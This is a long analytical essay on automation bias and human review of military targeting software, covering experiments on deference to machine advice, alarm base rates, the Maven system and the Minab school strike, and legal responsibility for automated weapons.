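A 2022 review of 17 experiments, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found that transparency tended to be beneficial, though results varied with the task and how the display presented the information.

These results are encouraging for planning software, but they may not carry over to a drone's target recogniser. Mercado and colleagues' participants could check the agent's reasons against information the agent lacked, while a drone pilot often has only the drone's own picture. A planning agent can also list the factors it weighed, such as speed or distance, but a learned recogniser has no such list. Developers can produce a heat map of the parts of the picture that most influenced the recogniser's score. If the map highlights a long, thin shape, the operator may still have only a few seconds to decide whether it is a gun barrel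 or a log.

Seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to catch. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices using a statistical model. Some participants could see how the model calculated its estimate, and others saw only the result. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Pricing apartments is very different from combat, but the result gives reason to doubt that an operator who can follow how the software reaches its output will also notice when that output is wrong.

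### Knowing how it works or knowing when it fails

For most decisions, operators benefit more from knowing when the software fails than from knowing how it works. A warning that a descending friendly jet could look like an anti-radiation missile would have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado more than access to the source code.

Such warnings have to be specific. Suppose recognition software is right 95% of the time in tests. If nine-tenths of the test pictures show clear weather and the rest show fog, the software could be right 98% of the time in clear weather and only 68% in fog, since 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95. An operator who has heard only the overall figure will trust the software far too much in fog.

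Operators do need to know something about how the software works, above all which information it has already used. Otherwise they may count the same evidence twice, as could happen with the Tornado's missing IFF reply. General experience with a weapon's accuracy would not show them which information the software had used.

With rule-based software, developers can often work out from the rules where it is likely to fail. With a learned recogniser, they depend mainly on testing, which finds only the failures that occur in the conditions tested. The operator's own view of the target is then the main protection against an unforeseen error. Ukraine's National Guard has improved that view by using more fibre-optic drones to avoid jamming. These drones trail a cable instead of relying on a radio signal, and they grew from about a fifth of the drones the Guard uses to 70 percent, according to Vivdych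 (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*. Unless the cable breaks, the pilot can watch the target and steer until impact.

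## When do people wrongly accept or reject a machine's advice?

An operator who knows where a weapon's software tends to fail must still decide whether to believe it on each track. Automation bias can lead to *errors of omission*, in which the operator misses a danger because the machine gave no warning, and *errors of commission*, in which the operator acts on a wrong warning or recommendation. Under-trust is the opposite failing, in which the operator disregards the machine when it is right. Researchers often call this *algorithm aversion*.

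*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives civilian examples of errors of omission and commission. In the first fatal American accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver made an error of omission, watching a film when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The British Post Office made errors of commission when it trusted a faulty accounting system, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Among weapon crews, the Patriot operators of 2003 acted on false warnings, while the crew of USS Vincennes is the usual example of trusting a system too little.

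A person's decision is biased if they trust an adviser more than its record justifies or ignore available evidence against its advice. A wrong decision is not always a sign of bias, since someone who reasonably follows an adviser with a good record, and has no other information, will sometimes be wrong. Most experiments on advice about the use of force measure how often people change their minds, which is only indirect evidence of bias.

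### Civilians who gave way

The most worrying results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), in which participants directed a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants beforehand that it could be wrong. Its advice was random and disagreed with the participant half the time.

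In the first experiment, 135 university students reversed their identification in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the second, 423 Americans recruited online reversed theirs in 67.3% of such rounds. Participants changed their decisions about whether to kill about as often. The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but when the robot disagreed, only 53.8% of their final answers were right. The online group's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing.

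Participants could not discover that the advice was random, because nobody told them after each round whether they had been right. Their average confidence in their first answers was about 56 out of 100, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given those beliefs, deferring to it made sense. Their mistake was to assume, without any evidence, that the robot was competent. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should test people with relevant expertise. Unlike these participants, an operator with a live display can also look again.

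In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answer, and did so 23% of the time.

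How often people switched their answers after advice from an AI depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. But the differences are small, and because switching is the right choice when the advice is correct, the rates measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason to accept help.

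### Cadets and soldiers who mostly did not

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had attended university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by an AI in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

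The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. The description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute this difference to military education. Timing may also explain it, since the cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with the public's 52%, although the analysis adjusted for this.

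The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and keeping a correct answer after the AI confirms it is not a rejection of advice. The public sample had 702 people with five easy rounds each, and about 45% of rounds came with AI advice. That makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The design could not test errors of omission, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

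An Australian experiment used a task closer to deciding whether to shoot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting colleagues with a remotely operated weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. Some clips had no label, and others had a correct or incorrect label like those that image-recognition software produces. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants made the correct decision. The researchers then darkened and blurred the clips for a second group, with the same result.

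The labels may still have had an effect. The second group had only 27 people. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated probability of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, but the sample was too small to distinguish even this gap from random variation. Participants also had plenty of time to judge for themselves, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake.

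The largest military study tested software that proposes targets for people to approve. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of such a system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026) and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The difference was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study.

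According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But approval rates alone do not show who judged better. If the software deserved less trust than the officers, the participants were right to be cautious. An explanation that leads people to approve more strikes is an improvement only if those strikes are justified. Participants could also have trusted both the software and the officers too much, which comparing the two would not reveal.

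### What makes people trust a machine more or less

These results conflict less than they seem to. Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's opinion, while the Australian trainees could watch the stranger for themselves. In the student experiment, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. People seem to rely on a machine most when they are unsure of what they saw. This is worrying for drone pilots whose software marks targets they can barely see.

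As with other automation, more reliable advice can make people less watchful. A 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Seeing the system make a mistake can have the opposite effect, as it did on many of the Australian trainees. Trust may therefore depend on whether the operator has just seen the system fail, even if its accuracy has not changed.

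The effects of time pressure and workload are harder to separate. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but in those rounds they had both less time and a less complete view of the aircraft. But in the drone experiments on overload, participants under heavy demand tended to use the automation less. An overloaded operator may accept the machine's recommendation as a shortcut, or may never read it.

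Experience helps if it teaches people how well a particular system performs, which general knowledge of AI does not. The cadets' response to the adviser's testing record suggests that people can learn to use that information.

Overruling a machine can also be dangerous. A crew may die if it wrongly dismisses a missile warning, but if it wrongly believes one, it can at least show that it followed the system. In both of Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, people were less ready to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, and the Israeli participants were most wary of the software when civilians were at risk. People may therefore be harder to persuade when a machine recommends killing. However, nobody in these experiments was in danger, and that caution could disappear when holding fire is the more dangerous choice.

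An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and evaluation criteria determine whether people exercise judgement as a duty or treat it as "friction to be minimized". If senior officers write a standing procedure instructing operators to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants, the officers are at fault, even if the operators' behaviour looks exactly like automation bias.

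Watching how people respond to a machine's advice is a better test of their trust than asking them about it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, several participants said they distrusted a computer's morals, and nobody with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But people may not know what influenced them. For the blurred clips in the Australian experiment, 37.7% of responses said a correct label had a positive effect, although the labels made no measurable difference to the decisions.

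### When most alarms are false

Accepting every alarm does more harm when real targets are rare, as they were for Patriot in Iraq. In an invented example, a system monitors 1,000 tracks, 10 of which are hostile. It flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 2% of the others.

- True alarms: 95% of 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 2% of 990 = 19.8
- Share of alarms that are right: 9.5 ÷ 29.3 = 32%

Two-thirds of the alarms are false, although the system mistakes only one harmless track in 50 for a hostile one. Firing every time the alarm sounds would make sense only if missing a hostile track were at least twice as bad as attacking a harmless one.

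An operator who approves 95% of alarms regardless of what they show would reject 5% of both the true and the false alarms. The share of approved attacks that are right would therefore remain 32%, even though a person had authorised every one.

An operator with independent evidence approves 90% of the true alarms and 20% of the false ones. That results in 8.55 correct attacks and 3.96 mistaken ones, so 68% of the attacks are correct. The operator also wrongly rejects about one hostile track that the system had detected.

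The improvement depends on how differently the operator treats true and false alarms:

*true per false alarm after review = true per false alarm before review × (share of true alarms approved ÷ share of false alarms approved)*

The better-informed operator raises the ratio of true to false alarms from about 0.5 among all alarms to about 2.2 among those approved, a factor of 90 ÷ 20 = 4.5. The operator who approves 95% of everything leaves the ratio unchanged.

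### Why a second look at the same data adds little

The false alarms in this example are the 2% of harmless tracks that look hostile in the system's data. A reviewer who sees only that data will often make the same mistake. Suppose that even a careful reviewer with plenty of time approves 90% of the true alarms and 80% of the false ones. The share of attacks that are correct then rises only from 32% to 35%.

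Independent evidence helps more, because it can be right when the machine is wrong. For a radar-guided weapon, that could be a camera image, a list of friendly flights due back, or a call to someone with a different view of the airspace.

Reviewing the same data as the software can still help, because a person may interpret them differently or notice something the software ignores. Some of the Australian trainees said they watched for body language and movement, which they thought an automated system would struggle to interpret. But such a review works only if the reviewer can see the original data. War on the Rocks describes software that filters out competing hypotheses and presents a single "best" target, which leaves the commander no alternatives to weigh.

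Reviewing alarms also does not prevent errors of omission. In the example, the system fails to flag an average of 0.5 hostile tracks, and an operator who looks only at flagged tracks will miss them. Someone has to watch the unflagged tracks too, even though there are 970 of them.

Making people think before they see the machine's advice may reduce overtrust, as such measures did in an experiment on planning healthy meals that Holbrook and colleagues cite. In their own experiments, however, participants had already committed to an answer when the robot spoke, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed. Thinking first probably helps more if the person has good evidence to think about.

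### How people do without the machine

People also make mistakes without automation, so it would be unfair to compare an automated weapon with a perfect human judge. For one set of clear clips, the researchers estimated that the Australian trainees would decide correctly 94% of the time when a stranger in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32% of the time when the stranger carried an unusually shaped camera, meaning they would usually have shot the person with the camera. These estimates are for clips with wrong labels, but the labels had no significant effect.

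*Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, opposes the common framing of the debate as humans against autonomous weapons. For a supervised weapon, the relevant error rate is that of the person and machine together. To continue the invented example, suppose an operator working without the software would recognise 80% of the hostile tracks and wrongly attack 1% of the others.

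| Who decides | Hostile tracks missed | Harmless tracks attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.5 | 19.8 |
| Software and an operator who approves 95% of alarms | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| Software and an operator with independent evidence | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Operator alone | 2.0 | 9.9 |

With these numbers, the software and the well-informed operator together make fewer errors of both kinds than the unaided operator. The operator who approves nearly everything attacks almost twice as many harmless tracks as the unaided operator, but misses half as many hostile ones. The objection is therefore right that automation can reduce total errors, but human approval adds almost nothing if the operator accepts nearly every alarm.

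Compared with the software alone, the well-informed operator prevents about 17 mistaken attacks for each additional hostile track missed. Whether that is better overall depends on what the missed track could destroy.

None of these experiments can show how often operators of real weapons wrongly accept or reject advice. Holbrook and colleagues' robot gave random advice, and the aircraft test chose at random whether its advice was right, while a weapon in service should be right far more often. Holbrook and colleagues also showed equal numbers of enemy and ally symbols, so their participants never faced conditions in which enemies are rare and most alarms are therefore false. A realistic test would keep hostile tracks rare and count both mistaken attacks and missed threats, with and without the software.

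## What is left for a person to decide when software proposes the targets?

Militaries also use software earlier in an attack, to help decide what to strike. A *decision-support system* proposes or ranks targets for people to approve and does not fire. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would keep firing at tracks that met its criteria if everybody walked away from the screens, but a decision-support system would attack nothing. The person who approves its targets is therefore in the loop. On the five-level scale that Bode and Watts adapted from Noel Sharkey, this person is at the second level when choosing from the software's list and at the third when approving a single target the software has selected.

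People who approve fixed targets, such as naval bases, can examine a target today and again tomorrow, which a Patriot air defence crew facing an incoming missile can't do. But their position can still resemble the crew's. They judge a case that a machine has assembled, often with no other source of information, and because most of its proposals are sound, they get little practice at spotting a bad one. Commanders, rather than an incoming missile, set their deadline by deciding how many targets to hit in a day.

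### How Maven gets from data to a strike

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military, is a well-documented example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. In February 2024, an official at US Central Command said Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of a night of strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, this was the first time the US military had publicly said so about individual strikes.

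An attack planned with Maven goes through roughly five steps:

1. The software gathers data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted communications and other sources, and shows them on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition programs search the pictures and video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. Analysts can confirm or correct the labels.
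3. Users can ask for targets of one kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the system rank them by strategic importance, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A large language model, which at the start of the Iran war was Anthropic's Claude, can summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.
4. Another program matches the target to a weapon. It proposes and ranks the units that could carry out the attack by how far away they are, how soon they could strike and how much fuel they would need.
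5. A person picks an option and orders the strike on the same screen. Afterwards, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Formally, the approver still decides everything important, including whether the object is what the label says, whether it is a lawful target and how much harm to civilians to accept. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up these decisions without loss of rigour. It cites an assessment of army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff from the 2003 Iraq war. But CSIS quotes no error rate from the assessment. Many of the 2,000 were presumably copying data between systems, and automating that work loses nothing, but a smaller team has fewer people who might happen to know that a record is wrong.

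Error rates exist for only one part of the system, the second step, which is recognising objects in images. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old for a technology that changes this fast, and they would not help much in judging the risk of error for a fixed site that already has a label in a database.

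### One target every 86 seconds

In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven existed. The White House says American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 strikes in a day is one about every 86 seconds. Over the 38 days, the average was one every four minutes or so. It is tempting to read the 86 seconds as the time an officer had to consider each target, but many people review targets at the same time:

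*average review time per target = people reviewing at any moment × time available ÷ number of targets*

| People reviewing at any moment | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 5,000 targets in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 29 minutes |

The team in the exercises had 20 people, but the number who reviewed targets for the Iran war is not public. The 5,000 figure comes from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. Processing a target is not the same as striking it, so the figure does not mean 5,000 attacks a day.

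On the first morning, the reviewers could also draw on earlier work. *Humans — not AI — are to blame* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command maintains a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and that people normally review the entries again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The 86-second figure does not show whether a target had received hours of attention that week or none for years.

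The table does show how quickly review time shrinks when the number of targets grows and the number of reviewers stays the same. More targets also mean more mistakes, even if each review is as careful as before. Suppose one record in 500 has an error that would lead to an attack on civilians, and review never catches these errors. A campaign against 100 targets would then have about a one in five chance of producing such an attack, and a campaign against 13,000 would produce about 26. The number for the larger campaign would probably be higher, because a longer list has to include sites that few people have looked at recently.

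### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during school hours. UN investigators found that two missiles struck the building a short time apart, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), an article on the human rights site YAC News that quotes their report at length. The first missile hit the lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

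Counts of the dead differ. UN investigators count at least 156, mostly children. The UN's news service says about 120 were children, in *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026). Earlier counts were higher. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials. A month later, the law professor Rebecca Crootof gave at least 175 in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026).

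The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall was built between them at some point from 2013 to 2016. The school had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The base was a legitimate military target, but the school was not. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, had misclassified the school, according to Just Security.

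*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an article in The Decoder, cites a Los Angeles Times report that at least one American analyst flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record. The central database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's Government Accountability Office had warned of long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

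The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, so the age of the images can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody looked at them closely, or somebody did and still took the building for part of the base.

Target vetting could also have caught the error. In this optional check under American doctrine, analysts verify the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. Reviewers who saw something odd could also have asked for software that compares new satellite images with old ones, but Albergotti could not establish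 whether they did.

### The March account and the September account

The first explanations blamed people. On 11 March, the New York Times reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and spoke of "human error in wartime". A week later, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build the target lists. They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and planners would have selected the Minab base, a fixed site, long before.

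In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to the summary in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), the review found outdated intelligence, a misclassified site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, adds staffing cuts to Bloomberg's list. Its headline overstates the findings it reports, in which AI is only one of several causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

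Crootof writes that the Pentagon hired about 166 people after 2022 to work on reducing civilian harm, then scrapped the civilian-harm policy and eliminated the positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. It is unknown whether any of those people would have examined the Minab record.

The two accounts agree that the record was wrong and that people had failed to correct it, but they differ on whether software contributed to what followed. The September account deserves more weight on that point because its sources had worked on the review, while several of Albergotti's were describing how the military normally selects targets. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, though, and "recommended" could mean two things. Maven may have identified the site from images and other data, or it may have taken an entry from the old list, ranked it and matched it to a Tomahawk. In the second case, the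 software repeated a human mistake, though it may also have made the entry look recently checked.

The Pentagon has published neither version. In March it put a general from outside Central Command in charge of the inquiry, according to *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the military. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had struck the school's site, but more than 120 days later there was still no final accounting. The military had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the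 inquiry was still unpublished in late October. In November, the legal scholars Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum were working from the available evidence (2026, *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*).

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded in its report, published on 17 September, that the school building "was the intended point of impact", which rules out a missile aimed at the base that missed. In paragraph 126, which Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) reproduces, the mission finds "reasonable grounds" for treating the strike as an indiscriminate attack, and therefore as an American war crime. It also notes there that the United States had not answered its requests for information or fully disclosed the US inquiry.

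American forces could have aimed accurately at the building without knowing it was a school if their records were wrong. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission's investigators thought they had acted recklessly. Opinio Juris disputes the war crime finding, and Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026).

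### Would it have happened without AI?

Crootof argues that the problem at Minab was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI. Good evidence supports this. The military's record was wrong years before the war, and American forces made similar mistakes before the Pentagon founded Maven in 2017. In October 2015, an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

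Software might have prevented the strike. A program comparing satellite images could have flagged the new wall, and a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against services like Google Maps could flag such anomalies for people to examine. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

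However, a wrong record harms nobody until someone acts on it. If CSIS's tenfold estimate is right, the United States could have struck only about 100 targets on the first day without Maven. The Minab base might have been among them because it was a naval installation near the Strait of Hormuz, and the school would probably still have been hit because of the same record. Or planners might have left the base for a later day, when someone had time to check the record. Crootof herself warns that AI spreads the effects of bad data with "unprecedented speed and scale".

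The false belief about the building could almost certainly have arisen without AI. Whether the strike could have happened without it is an open question, which the Pentagon could help answer by disclosing when and how the site was added to the first day's list. The answer affects the remedy, because removing Maven would leave the wrong records in place, while correcting the records would not give reviewers more time.

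### How to tell whether approval is a formality

Critics of Maven fear that human approval has become a formality. Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that it "could end up" as one because people rely on the machine's output. Manson describes an actual case in which an army artillery targeter who had begun as a sceptic ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is one person's experience, and it doesn't show how many of those targets were wrong or whether anyone else checked them before a strike.

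The most detailed testimony comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham. In April 2024, he reported in the magazine +972 that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the check often consisted of making sure that the target was a man. According to the officers, the military knew that about one in ten of the people marked had little or no connection to a militant group.

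The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, the reviews were too narrow as well as too short. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman marked by mistake, but it will pass every civilian man. A review time reported by someone who approved targets is better evidence than one calculated by dividing a day by the number of strikes. But the officers were anonymous and the military disputes their account, so the matter can't be settled without records.

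Such records probably exist for Maven, since people order strikes inside the program. Several kinds would help:

- how long each approver had a target's file open, and what they looked at;
- how often approvers rejected a proposal, and how often later checks showed that they were right;
- whether the screen showed the date of the images and the origin of the label;
- whether approvers could delay a strike without having to justify it to a superior.

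A high approval rate would not prove much by itself, because a careful approver will accept nearly everything if earlier reviewers have already removed the doubtful targets. Approvers' review is useful only if they reject bad proposals more often than good ones. The military could test this by including records it knows to be wrong in an exercise and counting how many the approvers catch. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the result would depend heavily on what the approvers could see besides the proposal itself.

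In the Minab case, the public does not know who approved the target, how long they spent on it, or whether their screen showed anything besides the old classification. The approver might have decided within seconds, but someone who studied the file for an hour could have made the same decision if the file described a naval facility and the analyst's note was in another system.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Maven requires a person to order a strike, but that person may have had no way to know the building was a school.

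## Who is legally responsible when an automated weapon kills the wrong people?

A court can convict someone of most war crimes only if they knew what they were attacking or knowingly took the risk, so it matters legally whether the person who ordered the strike at Minab knew the building was a school. Other forms of legal responsibility depend less on what one person knew. A military can discipline its members for carelessness, a state can owe compensation for what its forces did, and victims can try to sue the company that made the weapon.

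An invented case helps show what each route requires. In wartime, an air defence battery near a city is in semi-automatic mode. An airliner takes off, and the battery's software classifies it as a cruise missile. The operator has ten seconds to decide, sees a missile symbol and no IFF reply, and approves the engagement. The battery shoots down the airliner, killing all 150 people aboard.

### The case against the operator

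The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Prosecutors have to prove both intent and knowledge. The operator intended to destroy the target but thought it was a missile, and prosecutors would have to prove that the operator knew it was civilian.

Under the statute, this is a *mistake of fact*. It is a defence if it left the accused without the intent or knowledge the crime requires. The mistake does not have to be reasonable. Judges may doubt that anyone honestly held a very unreasonable belief, but this operator's belief matched the display.

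Some courts also convict people for recklessness, which means being aware of a serious risk and taking it anyway. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this standard to attacks on civilians during the siege of Sarajevo, and held that negligence was not enough. Crootof (2016) likewise writes in *War torts* that war crimes require intent or recklessness, depending on the violation. On USS Vincennes, an officer called out that the target might be an airliner. An operator who fires after hearing such a warning might be reckless. One who never thinks of an airliner before firing is at most negligent, even if a better-trained person would have.

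A national court could still convict the operator of manslaughter if its law punishes negligent killing. But soldiers of a state at war normally have *combatant immunity*, which prevents other countries from prosecuting them for lawful acts of war. In practice the operator's own country would have to bring the case, and it might be prosecuting the operator for following its own procedures.

Under military discipline, a superior can reprimand a soldier for carelessness or for breaking a standing order without proving a crime. But even a reprimand would be hard to justify if the operator followed the unit's training and orders.

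### Precautions and the presumption of civilian status

The laws of war also require care in choosing targets. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. For fighting at sea and in the air, the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions", a slightly weaker standard. The United States and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but many of its rules on precautions also bind them as customary law.

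In ten seconds, the operator might have time to check the track's altitude but not to call an air traffic controller. The people who planned the battery's deployment may have had weeks. They could have obtained airline schedules, connected the battery to civilian air traffic control, asked the government to close the airspace or narrowed the software's criteria for a missile. The short window limits only what was feasible for the operator. It counts against the planners if they could have foreseen that an operator would have ten seconds and no outside information.

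Under the protocol, a person also counts as a civilian in case of doubt, as does an object that normally serves civilian purposes, but the protocol does not specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the rule on persons applies only to substantial doubt and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The presumption helps an airliner only if somebody doubts the missile label, and an operator has little reason to doubt a display that shows "cruise missile" with no sign of uncertainty.

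Failing to take a feasible precaution is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute, but it can be evidence of recklessness and can make the state responsible.

### Does responsibility pass to someone else?

Commanders are liable for crimes they order. They can also be liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than actual knowledge. But this second kind of liability applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and the operator has not.

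If a commander puts an air-defense battery in automatic mode and the operator fails to stop it from shooting down an airliner, prosecutors seeking to convict the commander would have to show that choosing the mode was itself criminal, because software can't commit a crime. Their case would be strongest if the commander chose automatic mode knowing that the software had mistaken airliners for missiles before and that airliners were flying nearby. Human Rights Watch (2015), which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, called existing legal mechanisms "ill suited and inadequate" for the harm such weapons might cause.

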